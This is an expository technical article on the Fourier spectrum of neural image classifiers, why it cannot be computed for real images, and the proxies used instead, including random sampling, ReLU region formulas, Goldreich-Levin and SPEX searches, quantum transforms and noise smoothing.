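# The Fourier transform of an image classifier: why it cannot be computed directly and what is measured instead

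## What it means to take the Fourier transform of a classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". Mathematically, it is a function of the image's pixel values. The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a sum of waves, and the sizes of those waves, listed by frequency, form the function's *spectrum*. A classifier's spectrum would show how much of its output varies slowly, and how much rapidly, as the image changes. Nobody can compute it for real images, because the number of waves grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Since about 2018 researchers have instead measured *proxies*, computable quantities that each capture some part of the spectrum. They add noise to the inputs, filter a data set, add waves to the training labels, or sample the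 classifier along lines.

### One frequency for every pixel

Write an image as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one entry per pixel value, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The number of entries d is 784 for MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 grey images of handwritten digits. It is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 photographs have three colour values at each pixel, and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image, a common size for photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Choose one class and let f(x) be its score. The Fourier transform of f is

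f̂(k) = ∫ f(x) exp(−i k·x) dx

where the integral runs over all d pixel values and k·x means k₁x₁ + … + k_d x_d. The frequency k is itself a vector with d entries. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, explain, the entry kᵢ measures how quickly the output changes with the brightness of pixel i.

Since exp(i k·x) equals cos(k·x) + i sin(k·x), each k stands for one wave in the space of images. The wave oscillates along the direction of k and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. Its crests lie 2π/|k| apart, where |k| is the length of the vector. In two dimensions it looks like a set of parallel stripes, and the lecture notes *n-dimensional Fourier Transform* carry the picture over to n dimensions, where the stripes become parallel hyperplanes. Adding the waves back together, each with its own size, recovers the function:

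f(x) = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ f̂(k) exp(i k·x) dk

Papers differ in where they put the 2π, so their frequencies may need converting before they can be compared. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, leave it out of the exponent, as above. Xu and colleagues write exp(−2πi k·x), as does Woit (2020) in *Notes on Fourier Series and the Fourier Transform in d > 1*. With the 2π in the exponent, frequencies are measured in cycles per unit of distance, and the inverse transform has no (2π)⁻ᵈ factor. A frequency of 0.04 in those units is about 0.25 in the units used here.

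Two theorems make the spectrum useful even where nobody can compute it. Parseval's theorem equates the total squared size of a function with that of its spectrum, up to a constant:

∫ |f(x)|² dx = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ |f̂(k)|² dk

If f is the difference between a network's output and its target, the squared error is a sum of contributions from each frequency. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) uses this decomposition to calculate how strongly training acts on the error at each frequency. Most people train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which has no such simple decomposition.

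The convolution theorem concerns averaging. Replace the value of f at each point by a weighted average of its values nearby, with weights g. Mathematicians call the result the convolution of f and g, and its transform is simply the product of the two transforms:

(f ∗ g)(x) = ∫ f(y) g(x − y) dy has the transform f̂(k) ĝ(k)

If the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then ĝ(k) = exp(−σ²|k|²/2), so averaging multiplies each wave by a factor that shrinks quickly as |k| grows. With σ = 0.1, a wave with |k| = 10 keeps 61% of its amplitude, while a wave with |k| = 50 keeps about four millionths. Averaging over neighbours is therefore a *low-pass filter*, which keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods* that the Fourier space of a large model is often accessible only indirectly, through the convolution theorem.

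### The transform of a list of samples

A computer works with finitely many values of a function, and for those it uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). Given N evenly spaced samples f₀, …, f_{N−1}, the DFT is the list of numbers

F_m = Σₙ fₙ exp(−2πi mn/N), for m = 0, …, N − 1

Sampling f(t) = 2 cos t + cos 3t at eight points spaced π/4 apart, starting at t = 0, gives 3, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −3, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The DFT of these samples, for m = 0 to 7, is 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 8. The 8 at m = 1 comes from 2 cos t, and the 4 at m = 3 comes from cos 3t, which has half the amplitude. The entries at m = 5 and m = 7 mirror those at m = 3 and m = 1, as happens for any real-valued function. The squared samples add up to 20 and the squared DFT entries to 160, which is 20 times the number of samples, as Parseval's theorem requires.

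At these eight points, cos 5t and cos 3t take exactly the same values, so telling them apart requires a finer grid. The grid must also be regular, but the images in a data set are scattered irregularly through the space of possible images. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) uses two heuristic estimates for the frequency of functions sampled at such scattered points, because its authors knew of no reliable method.

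### Function frequency and image frequency

The word "frequency" has a second meaning in work on images that is easy to confuse with the first. *Image frequency* describes how rapidly brightness changes across neighbouring pixels within one image. A clear sky has low image frequencies, and a sharp edge or a fine fabric has high ones. A laptop can compute them almost instantly with a two-dimensional DFT of the image, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) uses this method. *Function frequency*, which Xu and colleagues call response frequency, is a property of the classifier f, not of a single image, and describes how rapidly the classifier's output oscillates as the input moves through the space of images.

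A checkerboard example shows the difference between them. Let u be a 28 by 28 pattern whose entries alternate between +1/28 and −1/28 from each pixel to the next, so u has length one, and let f(x) = u·x. A uniformly grey image scores zero, and so does an image that fades evenly from black on the left to white on the right. Only an image's checkerboard component affects the score, and this component has the highest image frequency that the pixel grid can hold.

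Although f depends only on the highest image frequency, f itself does not oscillate. Adding a faint checkerboard to any image, which raises half the pixels by 0.05 and lowers the other half by 0.05, increases the score by 1.4, and adding it again increases the score by another 1.4. The graph of f is a straight line along every straight line through the space of images, so the Fourier transform of f is zero everywhere except at k = 0, the lowest frequency.

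Belis and colleagues note that the convolutional layers of a neural network filter the image, not the model function, which would be far harder to filter. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures how sensitive a classifier is to low, middle and high image frequencies, because the function itself is not directly accessible. It treats a large share of sensitivity at low frequencies as a sign of a bias towards simple functions. This may well be a sensible measure for trained networks, but a linear function with checkerboard weights, which is about as simple as a function can be, would look like an extreme case of high-frequency behaviour on any such test.

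### Two test functions

Two functions have spectra simple enough to write down in any number of dimensions, which makes them good for checking what a proxy measures.

The *test wave* is f(x) = cos(κ u·x), where u is a vector of length one and κ (kappa) is the frequency. Its spectrum consists of two spikes, at k = κu and k = −κu. The vector u can point in any direction. In the reverse of the checkerboard example, u is the uniform image, with 1/28 at every pixel of an MNIST digit. The wave then depends only on overall brightness, which is the lowest image frequency, but with κ = 10 it completes a cycle each time every pixel brightens by 0.022.

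The *test classifier* is f(x) = sigmoid(s w·x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), w is a vector of length one and s is the steepness. It divides the space of images into two classes with a flat boundary at w·x = 0. On one side the output approaches 1, on the other it approaches 0, and it climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of about 4.4/s. Since f changes only along w, its whole spectrum lies on the line through the origin in that direction. Xu, Zhang and Cai give the transform of the closely related tanh function, and from it one finds that the wave at frequency k along this line has size

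π / (s sinh(π|k|/s))

apart from a spike at k = 0 for the average value of one half. For frequencies well below s this is close to 1/|k|. Above that it falls exponentially. At |k| = 5 a steep boundary with s = 10 gives 0.14, and a gentle one with s = 1 gives about one millionth.

Neither function decays to zero at large x, so the integral that defines the transform does not converge in the ordinary sense. Mathematicians handle such cases with distributions, which are objects, like the spikes above, that have meaning when integrated against a smooth function.

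### Labels, probabilities or logits

A classifier has several outputs, and the spectrum depends on which one a researcher transforms. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, which can take any value. It then converts the logits to probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

The test classifier's logit, probability and label share the same boundary but have different spectra. The logit, s w·x, is linear, so its spectrum is entirely at k = 0, however steep the boundary. The probability has the spectrum just given. The label is a step from 0 to 1 at the boundary, and the size of its waves is 1/|k| at every frequency, with no exponential cut-off.

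The spectrum of the probabilities also depends on the network's confidence. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but it makes s ten times larger and introduces much higher frequencies into the probabilities. A difference between two networks' probability spectra may therefore come from the shape of their decision boundaries or only from their confidence.

Researchers have studied different outputs. Xu and colleagues explain function frequency with a map from MNIST images to the labels 0 and 1. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) follows a network's probabilities between images. Rahaman and colleagues analyse the raw output of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers by zero. This output is piecewise linear, made of flat facets joined at creases. It can grow without limit, so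 its Fourier transform also has to be defined as a distribution, and the creases give it high frequencies that the test classifier's logit lacks. Rahaman and colleagues show that its spectrum can fall as slowly as 1/|k|² in directions perpendicular to a crease, but falls as 1/|k|ᵈ⁺¹ in almost all others. With d = 784 the exponents are 2 and 785, so a measurement along a randomly chosen direction could easily miss the high frequencies altogether.

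### Why researchers want the spectrum

Much of the interest comes from *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn low function frequencies before high ones. Rahaman and colleagues introduced the term, and Xu and colleagues called it the frequency principle. In one dimension, a DFT shows the bias directly. When Xu, Zhang and Cai train a network on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, it fits the three waves in order of increasing frequency. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers now widely regard the bias as one of the main ways gradient descent implicitly favours some solutions over others.

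A preference for slowly varying functions matters for generalization, the ability of a network to classify images it wasn't trained on. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and this preference would select the functions that treat similar images alike. Xu and colleagues add that the preference hurts when the target is the parity function, whose output flips whenever any single input bit flips. That function is all high frequency, and networks generalize badly on it.

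*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) says spectral bias partly explains why networks generalize on natural data, which it describes as having most of its energy in low frequencies. For an image classifier, these must be function frequencies, meaning that the correct label changes slowly as one moves through the space of images. Photographs also have most of their energy in low *image* frequencies, but that is a separate fact that does not support the argument.

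The other motive is sensitivity to small changes in the input, including the adversarial examples that attackers construct to make a network misclassify an image that looks unchanged to a person. Differentiating the inverse transform multiplies each wave by its frequency, which limits how steep f can be anywhere:

steepest slope of f ≤ (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ |k| |f̂(k)| dk

The thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) proves this bound, using the convention with 2π in the exponent. Both test functions reach the bound exactly, the wave with a steepest slope of κ and the classifier with s/4. Other functions stay below it. For example, a Gaussian bump exp(−a|x|²) in two dimensions has a steepest slope of 0.86√a, while the bound is 1.77√a, because its waves point in different directions and their slopes never all add up in one place. So a function without high frequencies cannot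 be steep, but one with many of them isn't necessarily steep.

Researchers disagree about whether a robust classifier should have a low-frequency spectrum. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite some who argue that smoothness guarantees robustness, and others who argue that a robust model has to be more complex than a fragile one. The test classifier suggests how both could be partly right. With s = 100 it has plenty of high frequencies, but it is steep almost only within a few hundredths of a unit of the boundary, and an image farther away can change slightly without any noticeable effect on the output. The spectrum adds up contributions from the whole space of images, and the sizes of the waves alone do not show where the classifier is steep.

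## Why the full transform cannot be computed for images

Eight samples were enough for the DFT of 2 cos t + cos 3t, which is a function of one variable. A function of two variables, sampled equally finely, needs an eight by eight grid, or 64 samples, and each further variable multiplies the number of samples by eight. A classifier of MNIST digits is a function of 784 variables, one for each pixel, so it would need 8^784 samples.

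### Counting the samples

Coarser sampling does not make the calculation feasible. The coarsest grid that can register a change has two values per pixel, black and white. It contains 2⁷⁸⁴ points (about 10²³⁶) for MNIST and 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) for CIFAR-10. A billion computers that had each classified a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ points. The result would also be very crude, since a DFT with two samples per pixel distinguishes only two frequencies per pixel: no change between black and white, and half a cycle.

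A more realistic limit of a trillion evaluations, or about 2⁴⁰, is enough to test every possible image of 40 pixels, slightly more than a six by six image, if each pixel can take two values. If each pixel can take 32 values, it is enough for eight pixels.

The fast Fourier transform (FFT), the algorithm behind nearly all practical uses of the DFT, does not make the computation feasible. Computing the DFT of M samples directly from the definition takes about M² steps, because each of the M entries is a sum over all M samples. The FFT splits these sums into smaller ones and reuses the results, which takes about M log M steps. For a million samples, this reduces a trillion steps to 20 million. But sampling the classifier at N values for each of d pixels gives M = Nᵈ samples, so the FFT takes about Nᵈ log(Nᵈ) steps. For MNIST at two values per pixel, it reduces about 10⁴⁷² steps to about 10²³⁹.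 The FFT cannot reduce this further by using fewer samples, because it needs all of them as input. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that even collecting the samples would be intractable.

Keeping only the simplest waves still leaves a long list. Belis and colleagues count the waves for functions of on/off variables, where each wave involves some subset of the variables. With 10,000 variables, about 50 million waves involve at most two of them. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 4.8 billion waves involve at most three.

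### Estimating one coefficient

All of this concerns the complete transform. A single coefficient is cheap, even for a large image.

Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube with d dimensions, and over this cube a function has a Fourier series with coefficients

c_m = ∫ f(x) exp(−2πi m·x) dx

The integral runs over the cube, and each entry of m is a whole number, the number of cycles that the wave completes as one pixel goes from black to white. (The series treats the cube as one tile of a repeating pattern.) Because the cube has volume one, c_m is simply the average of f(x) exp(−2πi m·x) over uniformly random images. So one can draw n random images, run the classifier on each, and average the products. If |f| never exceeds 1, as with a probability, the expected squared error is

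(∫ |f(x)|² dx − |c_m|²) / n ≤ 1/n

and the typical error is at most 1/√n. The number of pixels does not appear. Ten thousand random images give an error of about 0.01 whether each image has two pixels or 150,528 values.

Computer scientists use the same estimate for functions of bits. In *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on randomness and computation, Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) show that estimating a coefficient to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, takes about (1/ε²) log(1/δ) random samples. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives the same rate for any bounded function on strings of bits.

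Large coefficients are also rare. On the cube, Parseval's theorem takes the form

Σ |c_m|² = ∫ |f(x)|² dx ≤ 1

so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have size τ or more. No classifier's probability has more than 100 coefficients of size 0.1 or above, however many pixels its images have.

The large coefficients are hard to find because there are so many candidates. Even if no wave completes more than one cycle per pixel, each entry of m can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴, coefficients for MNIST. About 1.4 million random images are enough to estimate all of them simultaneously to within 0.05, with 99% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. But finding the large ones this way would still require computing about 10³⁷⁴ averages. Rubinfeld and Peng note that even for functions of bits, nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients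 from uniformly random samples alone.

The list of large coefficients can also be empty. Take the test wave that follows overall brightness, with κ = 10, on MNIST-sized images. Over the whole of space its spectrum is two spikes. On the cube, it completes only 0.057 of a cycle per pixel, which is not a whole number, so it spreads over an enormous number of the cube's waves, and none of its coefficients exceeds

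(sin(5/28) / (5/28))⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.015

The test classifier with checkerboard weights and a steep boundary (s = 100) has an average of one half, and its next largest coefficient is only about 0.008. Both classifiers are about the simplest functions one could write down, yet a search for coefficients above 0.1 would find only the average of each.

### Random images and real ones

Another problem is that almost nothing in the cube looks like a photograph. A uniformly random image has independent pixels and resembles the static on an untuned television. With 784 pixels, its average brightness is about 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. MNIST digits have an average brightness of about 0.13, which is more than 30 standard deviations lower, so even a trillion random images would almost certainly include none as dark as a typical digit.

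The coefficients c_m therefore describe how a classifier behaves on static. Training does little to control this behaviour, since the training images contain no static. Two networks that agree on every photograph can have quite different coefficients, so an exact list of the c_m would be of little use for understanding how a classifier treats photographs.

Sampling only at real photographs does not work either, because there are too few of them. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) give a counting argument in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. In d dimensions, roughly 2ᵈ low frequencies, meaning those of at most one cycle per unit of distance, can be placed at least half a cycle per unit apart. On a data set of N images, each wave is a list of N numbers, and at most N such lists can be linearly independent. MNIST has 60,000 training images but about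 10²³⁶ of these separated low frequencies. Infinitely many mixtures of low-frequency waves therefore take exactly the same values on every training image, and those values cannot determine which mixture the classifier is. To separate even the low frequencies, the number of images would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

The 1.4 million random images were enough to estimate every coefficient because different waves are uncorrelated over uniformly random images. Averaging therefore isolates one wave, and the rest cancel. Photographs are alike in many ways, so different waves can be correlated over them, and the averages then mix those waves.

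A data set leaves much of a classifier's behavior undetermined. Rahaman and colleagues train two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to classify points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. Both networks are almost perfectly accurate on the curve but assign quite different classes away from it. Estimators that work from a data set therefore cannot recover the full transform. Kiessling and Thor's, for example, recovers averages over parts of the spectrum.

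### A closed formula for ReLU networks

A network's weights are known, however, and for one kind of network Rahaman and colleagues derive the Fourier transform directly from them, without sampling.

Each flat facet of a ReLU network's output covers one flat-sided region of the space of images, a polytope, in which every image switches on the same hidden neurons. There f(x) = W_ε x + b_ε, where ε labels the region, and the gradient is the constant vector W_ε. Since differentiating a function multiplies each of its waves by ik, one can recover the transform of f from the transform of its gradient, which gives

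f̂(k) = −i Σ_ε (W_ε·k / |k|²) 1̂_ε(k), with 1̂_ε(k) = ∫ exp(−i k·x) dx over region ε

The offsets b_ε drop out because f has no jumps. (Rahaman and colleagues print the factor as +i, which makes no difference to the sizes.)

In one dimension the formula is easy to check. Three ReLU neurons can produce a triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two regions have a non-zero slope, +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the sum over them comes to

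f̂(k) = 2(1 − cos k) / k²

which is the well-known transform of a triangle.

In higher dimensions the hard part is 1̂_ε(k), the transform of the region itself. Rahaman and colleagues compute it with a recursive method due to Diaz, Le and Robins. The method writes the integral over a polytope as a sum of integrals over its flat sides, each with a weight proportional to 1/|k|. The integral over each side is in turn a sum of integrals over the faces that bound that side, with another factor of 1/|k|. This repeats until the recursion reaches a face perpendicular to k. The wave is constant on such a face, so the integral is the size of the face times a phase.

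For a unit square, this produces two different rates. If k points straight along one axis, it is perpendicular to two of the sides, the recursion stops after one step, and the transform falls off as 1/|k|. If k points diagonally, the recursion continues to the corners and the transform falls off as 1/|k|². A polytope in d dimensions has faces of every dimension from d − 1 down to 0, so the possible rates run from 1/|k| to 1/|k|ᵈ. The factor W_ε·k/|k|² contributes one more power, and the complete result is

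f̂(k) = Σₙ Cₙ(k) / |k|ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, …, d

where the term for n is present only if k is perpendicular to a face with d − n dimensions. The term for n = 0 contributes only at k = 0. This is where the rates of 1/|k|² perpendicular to a crease and 1/|k|ᵈ⁺¹ in almost every other direction come from.

These rates apply only above some frequency, which can be very high when there are many dimensions. For a 784-dimensional cube with k along its long diagonal, the power law starts only when |k| is well above 50. At lower frequencies the transform falls roughly as exp(−|k|²/24), and at |k| = 100 it is about 10⁻²⁰⁵.

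Nobody can evaluate the formula for a large network. Rahaman and colleagues cite earlier results that the number of linear regions grows polynomially with a network's width and exponentially with its depth. The first hidden layer of their MNIST network has 256 neurons. Each neuron divides the 784-dimensional input space in two along a hyperplane, and 256 hyperplanes in general position divide it into 2²⁵⁶ regions, about 10⁷⁷. The next five layers can divide these further. The recursion within each region is also impractical, since even a cube in 784 dimensions has 3⁷⁸⁴ faces, counting those of every dimension.

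Belis and colleagues seem to overstate the derivation's usefulness when they credit it with allowing efficient estimation of the Fourier coefficients of ReLU networks. In their experiments on functions of one variable, Rahaman and colleagues measured the spectrum with an ordinary DFT on a grid of 200 points. They say that evaluating the coefficients explicitly requires a prohibitive amount of computation for inputs like MNIST, where they experimented with altered training labels instead. For a single coefficient on the cube, averaging over random images takes far less computation than the formula.

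The formula is more useful for what it implies about ReLU networks in general. The numerators Cₙ are at most of the order of the number of regions times the network's steepest slope, so a network with few regions and gentle slopes cannot have large high-frequency coefficients. This is consistent with experiments in which Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit a single sharp spike in one dimension. The networks reached higher frequencies when they were deeper or allowed larger weights, while extra width helped much less. The argument covers only piecewise linear functions, so it applies to a ReLU network's logits but not to its probabilities. It also does not apply to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier today, because they use smooth activation functions and multiply internal values together.

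### Inputs of one or two dimensions

When the input has only one or two variables, researchers compute the DFT directly. Rahaman and colleagues do this in two dimensions to compare a network with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point according to the closest training examples. They train both on points along a flower-shaped curve, take an FFT of the predicted probabilities over a box, and add up the coefficients at each distance from the origin. The network's spectrum falls off faster with frequency than that of every nearest-neighbour classifier they tried.

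The most systematic study of this kind is by Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, who ask which functions a network tends to represent before any training. They draw random weights, evaluate the network on a regular grid between −1 and +1 in each variable, and compute a DFT. They then reduce the spectrum to one number, the average frequency weighted by the sizes of the coefficients:

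C = Σ k |f̃(k)| / Σ |f̃(k)|

With two inputs, each random network is a small greyscale picture, so one can also look at the function directly.

Networks with ReLU activations almost always computed low-frequency functions, at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the average frequency rose steeply with depth and with larger weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the average frequency low, while multiplying internal values raised it. Width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency, by making its weights the coefficients of a Fourier series. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise, and they found the network practically useless for learning. They conclude that the preference for low frequencies comes largely from the choice of components and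 is present before gradient descent starts.

For the test wave, C equals the wave's own frequency. But for a classifier's label that steps from 0 to 1 in the middle of the grid, the coefficients are proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and C depends on the highest frequency the grid can represent. It is about 4 when frequencies up to 16 are counted, and about 12 when frequencies up to 64 are counted. Teney and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the network's raw output, which has no such jump.

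It is less certain how far the results apply to images. Teney and colleagues say that they used mostly small models and data partly so that they could compute Fourier decompositions. In an experiment on handwritten digits with a coloured band alongside, they measured complexity by how much a standard compression algorithm could shrink a list of the network's outputs. This measure had correlated closely with the Fourier one in two dimensions. Networks that started out simple by this measure learned to rely on the colour, the easier cue, and accuracy on the digits was best at a medium level of complexity. This is reasonable evidence that the preference matters for images, although the experiment did not measure frequencies.

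### Switching parts of an image on and off

A large image becomes manageable if one gives up on individual pixel values. Divide the image into n regions and allow each region only two states, visible or covered. The classifier's output is then a function of n bits m₁, …, mₙ, and its Fourier transform is

F(k) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^(k·m) f(m)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks and k is also a string of n bits. Each k picks out a set of regions, and the number of regions in the set, called its order, plays the part of frequency.

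Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when both a cat's ears and its whiskers are visible, and 0 otherwise. There are four masks, and the four coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for the ears, −1/4 for the whiskers and 1/4 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is an interaction, and it would be zero if each region just added its own amount to the output.

With 16 regions there are 65,536 masks, so a computer can try them all and calculate the transform exactly. With 196 regions, a 14 by 14 division that is common in vision transformers, there are about 10⁵⁹ masks. An exact calculation is again infeasible, but in this case there is an efficient way to search for the large coefficients.

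The method goes back to a 1989 theorem in cryptography by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains how to read it as an algorithm for finding large Fourier coefficients, and credits Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour with that reading. Their version, which Rubinfeld and Peng work through, decides the bits of k one at a time. Once it has fixed the first j bits, a family of 2ⁿ⁻ʲ possible coefficients remains, and the algorithm needs the sum of their squares. It can get this sum without knowing any of the coefficients, because the sum equals the average of

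f(y, x) χ(y) f(y′, x) χ(y′)

where x is a random setting of the last n − j regions, y and y′ are two independent random settings of the first j, and χ(y) is +1 or −1 according to whether y covers an even or odd number of the regions chosen so far (or leaves them visible, depending on which state counts as 1). Each sample costs two runs of the classifier. If the sum is too small to contain a coefficient of size τ, the algorithm discards the whole family. Otherwise it fixes one more bit each way and continues. By Parseval's theorem, at most 1/τ² families at each stage can have a sum of τ² or more, so the search follows a limited number of branches through n stages and never faces all 2ⁿ sets.

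The algorithm has to choose its own inputs, which is possible for anyone who can run the classifier on any image. The amount of computation depends heavily on the threshold τ. Estimating each sum to the required accuracy of about τ² takes about 1/τ⁴ samples, and each stage has about 1/τ² sums. In this basic form, a threshold ten times lower therefore takes about a million times more computation.

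*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) uses the algorithm because exactly decomposing an arbitrary function of bits is not generally tractable. *Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm* describes it as a great advantage that the method assumes nothing about the function, so one can apply it to any function and hope for large coefficients. But a function may have few or none, as with the two test functions. If every pixel of an MNIST-sized image is its own region, either black or white, the steep checkerboard classifier has no coefficient above 0.015 apart from its average, and the brightness wave with κ = 10 has none above four millionths. The search would find almost nothing for the first and nothing for the second.

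To explain large models, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that in real models a few coefficients account for most of the output and that each of these involves few parts of the input. Under those assumptions, the method handles inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, which can be words, documents or image patches.

SPEX deliberately uses aliasing, the effect that makes cos 3t and cos 5t indistinguishable at eight sample points. It evaluates the model on a small, structured set of 256 masks. The DFT of the results has 256 entries, each the sum of all the true coefficients that alias to it. If only a few true coefficients are large, most entries contain at most one large coefficient. To identify it, SPEX repeats the measurement with shifted masks, in which certain regions swap between visible and covered. Each shift either flips the entry's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending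 on which set of regions the coefficient belongs to, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. Kang and colleagues choose the shifts from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so that SPEX can still identify the set when small coefficients add noise to the pattern. In a sentence such as "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the pair "never" and "fails", which methods that score each word separately wrongly treat as two positive words.

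For an input with 100 parts, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to search the roughly 79 million possible interactions among up to five parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It relies on the observation that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. On examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one part from an important set left another important set more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning functions with this structure, so ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits a collection of trees to the results, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which takes little computation.

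Some of the evidence comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to it, with 60 to 85 image patches and words as the parts. About 200 coefficients predicted the model's output as faithfully as the full set extracted from the trees. They tested the predictions on 1,000 new random masks per example. This is a fair check of the assumption, because a short list of coefficients could not predict the output well if the spectrum were spread thinly over billions of sets. The choice of method matters a good deal when there are few runs. On most of the tasks, at the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, SPEX itself was no better at identifying influential parts than a linear model with no interactions.

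Even a complete transform over masks differs from the classifier's full spectrum. It describes a single image, and a random mask covers about half of that image, so the model still receives unusual inputs, though less strange ones than static. Order also differs from function frequency. A linear logit has only coefficients of order zero and one, however large its weights. For the brightness wave with κ = 10, on a uniformly grey image of brightness 0.13 divided into 16 patches that turn black when covered, most of the squared size belongs to sets of about 13 patches. But a classifier that changes abruptly as one patch gradually brightens could also have order one, because masking compares only the patch covered and uncovered.

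### The quantum Fourier transform

Quantum computers can perform Fourier transforms that are far too large for ordinary computers. A register of n quantum bits (qubits) has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, and the quantum Fourier transform acts on all of them at once. For functions of bits, the transform takes one simple gate per qubit. With black-and-white MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, it would take 784 gates, while the FFT would take about 10²³⁹ steps. Belis and colleagues argue that this could make it practical to shape a model's spectrum directly, for instance by weakening its high frequencies.

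Their proposal is mainly about new models that exist as quantum states, especially generative ones, where measuring the state produces a new sample. It does not offer a way to load an existing classifier and read out its spectrum. The coefficients end up as amplitudes, which nobody can read directly. One can change them with further quantum operations or draw frequencies at random, each with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. A frequency with a coefficient of 0.1 would turn up in about one draw in a hundred. Random draws could still show how a spectrum divides between low and high frequencies, which is much of what researchers want to know, but only for a function already encoded in the amplitudes. In the quantum models people usually propose for classification, the image enters through the settings of the gates instead, so the quantum Fourier transform is not a transform over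 the space of images.

Belis and colleagues describe other limits. The transform acts on amplitudes, while a generative model's probabilities are the squares of amplitudes, so a filter with a simple effect on the amplitudes has a more complicated effect on the probabilities. Training quantum circuits is slow and resource-intensive. A quantum computer also cannot weaken high frequencies with certainty. It has to attempt the filter, measure an extra qubit, and start again if the result is wrong, which rules out strong filters on large inputs.

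One filter that Belis and colleagues describe multiplies each coefficient by (1 − 2θ)^|k|, where |k| is the coefficient's order. With θ = 0.1, applying this filter to a state that holds a single 784-bit image would succeed with probability 0.82⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁶⁸. But they also show that an ordinary computer can easily apply the same filter to the probability distribution of a data set, by picking an image from the data set at random and flipping each bit with probability θ. The resulting images follow a distribution in which each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients has shrunk by exactly the right factor, although the computer has not calculated any of them.

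## Adding random noise to the input

Flipping random bits weakens the high-order coefficients of a distribution without the need to calculate them. Adding Gaussian noise similarly weakens the high-frequency waves of a classifier that takes ordinary pixel values, and it only requires running the classifier.

### Noise as a low-pass filter

Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, run the classifier, and average the output over many draws of the noise. This gives a smoothed classifier

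f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)] = ∫ f(x + y) g(y) dy

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, E is the average over z, and g is the density of the noise. A Gaussian is symmetric, so the integral is the convolution f ∗ g, and by the convolution theorem f_σ has the transform

f̂(k) exp(−σ²|k|²/2)

For the test wave, this follows from a trigonometric identity:

cos(κ u·(x + σz)) = cos(κ u·x) cos(κσ u·z) − sin(κ u·x) sin(κσ u·z)

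Because u has length one, u·z is a standard Gaussian number. Averaged over the noise, sin(κσ u·z) is zero and cos(κσ u·z) is exp(−σ²κ²/2), so smoothing returns the same wave with a smaller amplitude. At σ = 0.1, the wave keeps the same 61% of its amplitude as before for κ = 10, and almost none for κ = 50. On an MNIST-sized image, this noise moves the input by about 2.8, more than four wavelengths of the κ = 10 wave. That wave still keeps most of its amplitude because nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to u.

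As with a single Fourier coefficient, the number of noisy copies needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of pixels. If f is a probability, averaging its values over 10,000 noisy copies of an image estimates f_σ(x) with a typical error of at most 0.005. Noise pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and if they are clipped back to that range, the averaging no longer applies the same filter. On a black image, clipping at σ = 0.1 raises the average brightness by 0.04, which shifts the phase of the brightness wave with κ = 10 by 1.8 cycles.

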